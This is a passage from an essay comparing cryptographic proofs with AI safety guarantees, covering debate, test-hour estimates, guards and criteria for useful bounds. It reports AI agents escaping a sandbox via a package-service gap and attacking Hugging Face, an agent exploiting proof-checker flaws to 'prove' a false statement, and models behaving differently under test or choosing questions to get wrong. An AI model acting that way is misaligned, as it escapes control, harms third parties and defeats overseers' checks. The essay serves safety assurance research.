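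Dai was right that cryptography has produced both wrong proofs, such as OCB2's, and wrong definitions, such as Krawczyk's model of TLS. Computer-checked proofs have since weakened his objection about wrong proofs, but they do much less to prevent wrong definitions.

### What a loose proof can still do

A proof that guarantees nothing at the sizes used in practice can still help someone choose between designs. Regev's theorem is far too loose to guarantee the security of an LWE system with n = 1,024, but a designer who made the errors at least as large as the theorem requires would have avoided Arora and Ge's later attack without knowing any of the theorem's constants.

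The debate theorem is useful in a similar way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues draw the general lessons that the two debaters should have different jobs and should state their uncertainty. In their example of an AI writing software, Alice has to supply enough tests to show that her program probably works even if Bob doubts each test a little. If she can't find a robust argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim. Fragile arguments therefore make debate less useful, but they don't help a dishonest Alice win.

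Some long arguments may be stable enough. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is the majority verdict, the argument's stability is 4, however many studies there are.

These uses require only a comparison between designs, but deciding whether to deploy a system requires a numerical bound. Cryptographers' proofs that certain AI safeguards can't work are generally asymptotic too, so by themselves they don't establish what happens at a particular size.

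### How rarely critical systems may fail

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants have long had to estimate the probability of rare disasters. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) applies that experience to AI. A typical requirement for the most serious failures of an aircraft system is a probability below 10^-9 per hour. Evaluators should also say how confident they are in the figure, for example 95%.

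Testing can't easily establish such a rate. The 3/N rule for simulation runs applies here too, so 95% confidence that the rate is below 10^-9 per hour requires about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or 340,000 years.

AI developers can shorten the testing by running copies in parallel, and a million copies would need about four months. But the result applies only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both. A model that detects a test may behave differently. If the developer changes the model, earlier test hours no longer count in full. Bloomfield and Rushby think random testing, attempts to provoke bad behaviour and similar checks provide "very low confidence" for systems whose inner workings nobody understands.

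A guarantee should also state its unit. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) describes two kinds of target in *IEC 61508*, an international safety standard. The first limits the failure rate of a system that works continuously, such as collision avoidance, and the second limits the probability that an emergency shutdown fails when someone needs it. Comparing an error rate per question with the first kind of target requires converting it to errors per unit of time. At one answer per second, a 5% error rate means 180 wrong answers an hour.

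*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) converts an aviation failure rate into a required accuracy for image classifiers. The most lenient level in aviation allows one failure per thousand hours. If every mistake counted as a failure, a classifier that processes ten images a second would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to reach that level. The best classifiers at the time were wrong more than once in a hundred images, though models have improved since then.

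Most wrong answers do no serious harm, so they don't all need a bound of 10^-9. Engineers can also add a *guard*, a simpler component that checks the main system's outputs and blocks unsafe ones. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards that provide strong assurance by themselves. They warn against assuming that two components fail independently, even if different teams built them. Scientist AI is an extreme case of this problem, because its guardrail relies on the same network that it checks.

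They say Guaranteed Safe AI goes further than other proposals but covers only three of the eight steps in their account of safety engineering: a model of the environment, safety requirements and verification. It doesn't explicitly include the search for hazards, the check that the requirements deal with those hazards, or the overall argument for safety. They consider these the hardest steps and the most likely to go wrong.

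Aircraft engineers use very little formal verification, yet reportedly no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. The requirements themselves were at fault. Before the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, engineers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. Easier proofs would therefore mostly improve verification, which aviation already does well. For AI systems, verification is still hard, and the other steps, such as setting the requirements, don't get any easier.

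### What a proof of safety depends on

In July 2026, AI agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from an isolated test environment, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand, but the agents got out through a gap in the service that supplied software packages, the one component with limited internet access.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, use the incident to compare tests with proofs. One working attack is enough to show that a system is unsafe, while "no attack exists" is a claim about every possible input. Logicians call "an attack exists" a Σ1 statement and "no attack exists" a Π1 statement. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe, but someone may still be able to prove that a particular program is. The usual method is to find a property that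 holds at the start, still holds after every step and rules out a violation.

The impossibility result doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because a machine with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states, and in principle one could check them all. Kang and Kim point out that nobody can do this when n is in the billions, so the exception is of no practical use.

Suppose that someone does find a proof. Kang and Kim give four conditions under which it would show that the deployed system is safe:

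1. The program that checks the proof accepts only valid proofs. In 2026 the developers of Lean fixed several flaws that violated this condition. An OpenAI agent had turned one of them into two separate "proofs" of a false statement.
2. The axioms and rules behind the proof are consistent. No such theory can prove its own consistency, but this is one assumption shared by every proof in the theory, and logicians have studied it for a century.
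3. The formal definitions mean what people intend. A proof that a program meets its specification doesn't show that the specification really means "no escape".
4. The mathematical model matches the deployed system. OpenAI's tests treated the package service as a way to fetch software, but the agents could also make it send requests of their choosing. A proof based on the same model would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

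Many failures in cryptography fit this list. Bluetooth's pairing protocol and TLS with CBC both violated the fourth condition, the one attackers can test directly on the deployed system.

Kang and Kim treat assurance as all or nothing, so that passing any number of tests gives no assurance about the next input. That is reasonable when an attacker chooses the input, but too strict for random failures, where three billion hours without a failure would be strong evidence that failures are rare. Their four conditions also don't require the proven bound on risk to be small, so a proof could meet them all and show only that the risk is at most 100%.

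### Criteria for a useful guarantee

The following criteria cover that gap. Each comes from a failure or a near miss in one of the two fields.

1. The guarantee names every quantity. Bellare and colleagues put the attacker's time, queries and advantage into their theorems for this reason. Rousseau's factoring theorem leaves one constant unspecified, so nobody can use it to tell whether a 2,048-bit key is in danger.

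2. It has a value at the deployed size. QUAD's designers needed n above 350 for their proof and recommended 160. AI systems also change after their release. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, stress that other industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system is retired, so developers should also state which version of a model the value applies to.

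3. It shows how much strength the proof loses between assumption and conclusion. The early proofs for TLS 1.3 lost about 80 of 128 bits with a trillion sessions. The debate theorem loses a lot too. For ε = 0.01, a stability of 2 and eight levels of argument, it guarantees that Alice is right on more than 95% of questions. But its formal statement allows her best strategy to fail on at most ε/ρ^(d+1) of them, which is one in 51,200 and not one in 100. The same limit applies to questions on which her arguments are unstable.

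4. Its assumptions are testable, and it is clear what result would refute them. Designers of proof systems relied for years on a conjecture about proximity gaps that turned out to be false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer a partial test for debate, because Alice's average reward falls below a known threshold if she can't find answers and arguments that meet the conditions. A high reward is less informative, since it could also mean that Bob is playing badly.

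5. It specifies whether the limit applies to the worst case or the average. Ordinary image classifiers are right on most photographs, yet an attacker can fool them with a change that nobody would notice. UK AISI has the same concern about a model that chooses which questions to get wrong.

6. It covers repeated use and many copies. Sweet32 worked because servers kept using one key for too long, and some message authentication codes lose 20 bits of security when an attacker can choose among a million users. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks may become intolerable when AI repeats them on a vast scale. Identical copies of a model are also likely to make the same mistakes.

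7. It includes a comparison with the best known attack or a measured failure rate. Dziugaite and Roy gave a measured error rate next to their bound, so readers can see how loose the bound is. The MQDSS designers compared their scheme with the wrong attack and missed a much cheaper one.

8. Someone independent has checked the proof. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who were not among the original authors of the debate paper, found the error in its main theorem and corrected it. The first version had defined stability with the wrong kind of probability. For computer-checked proofs, Kang and Kim suggest using a second, independent checker.

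A guarantee could meet every criterion and still cover something unimportant. VaultGemma's privacy bound does well on most of them but offers no protection against dangerous recipes that appear in many documents. Feakins and colleagues would probably object to a fixed checklist for a related reason. They oppose turning safety arguments into rigid standards and warn of "paper safety", in which a document merely confirms what its writers already believed.

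The list is better suited to catching exaggeration. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports formal verification as one approach among several but thinks many papers claim too much for it. In the table below, the encryption standard is AES in Galois/Counter Mode (GCM), as used in TLS 1.3. The debate figures are for the example in the third criterion. The neural-network bound is the one Finzi and colleagues worked out for a language model with 20 training tokens per parameter.

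| Criterion | AES-GCM in TLS 1.3 | Debate theorem | Scientist AI theorem | Guaranteed Safe AI | Language-model bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named quantities | Yes | Yes, except for a hidden constant | Yes | Different for each application | Yes |
| Value at the deployed size | Advantage of about 2^-57 after 2^24.5 records | None for a real model | None | None yet for physical harm | Loss of at most about 3.8 nats per token |
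| Loss between assumption and conclusion | Small, mainly the birthday term | One exception in 51,200 becomes up to one error in 20 | A factor of C_bad, which is unknown | Errors in the world model add to the risk | About 1.8 nats above the training loss |
| Testable assumptions | Yes, anyone can attack AES | Partly, through stability and Alice's reward | Tests can refute a claimed R_shell but can't confirm it | Partly, through experiments and monitoring | Partly, by checking that new text resembles the training data |
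| Worst case or average | Worst attacker within the stated limits | Average over questions | Probability of a dangerous Predictor | Worst case that the model allows, or a probability | Average over tokens |
| Many uses and copies | Limit on the data per key | Wrong answers add up | Separate limit for each training step | Some certificates cover a whole run | No limit on the total loss |
| Comparison with attacks or measurements | Known attack close to the birthday term | One small experiment, which didn't reach honest play | None | None for physical harm | Measured gap much smaller than the bound |
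| Independent check | Other cryptographers found and repaired a flaw | Later co-authors found and corrected an error | Short proof that readers can follow | A small program can check each proof | Later work uses a similar bound but shares authors |
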